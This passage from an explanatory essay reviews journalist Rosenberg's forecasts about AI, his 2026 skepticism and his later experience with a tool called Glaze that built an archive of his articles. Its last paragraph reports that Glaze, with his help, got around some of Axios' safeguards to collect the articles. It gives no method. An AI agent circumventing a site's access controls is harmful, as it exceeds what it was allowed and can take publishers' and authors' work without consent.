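Rosenberg made his earliest documented forecast about AI in this period about three months before ChatGPT appeared. He told Axios' *Demystifying AI* (2022) that AI would keep getting "astonishingly better" at suggesting possibilities and extending patterns. He also expected that, for the foreseeable future, people would remain the judges of which possibility was best. The second prediction no longer fully holds, since a computer can now judge a proof that AI helped to write. It still describes his session with Glaze, in which he decided what counted as a bug.

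He also said AI would always be a tool, though one independent enough for people to mistake it for something autonomous. This claim is harder to test, because almost any behavior by an agent could fit it.

His skepticism in July 2026 has a mixed record too. Four months after he mocked the industry's promises, AI had helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The proof makes the industry's forecasts harder to dismiss, though it doesn't settle when AGI will arrive. Rosenberg had said he looked for everyday accomplishments and ignored benchmark scores. That is a sensible way to find out whether a product is useful to people like him, but it is slow to reveal what AI can do for specialists.

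Rosenberg changed his mind when a tool passed his test. After Glaze built his archive, he wrote that a world of abundant software made for one person's needs was "a real possibility," and that he found it exciting. But he was uneasy that he had to help Glaze get around some of Axios' safeguards to collect his own articles, since anyone could use the same kind of tool to take other people's work. He expected that for every hour such apps save, people would need many more to work out authorship, intellectual property rights and payment.
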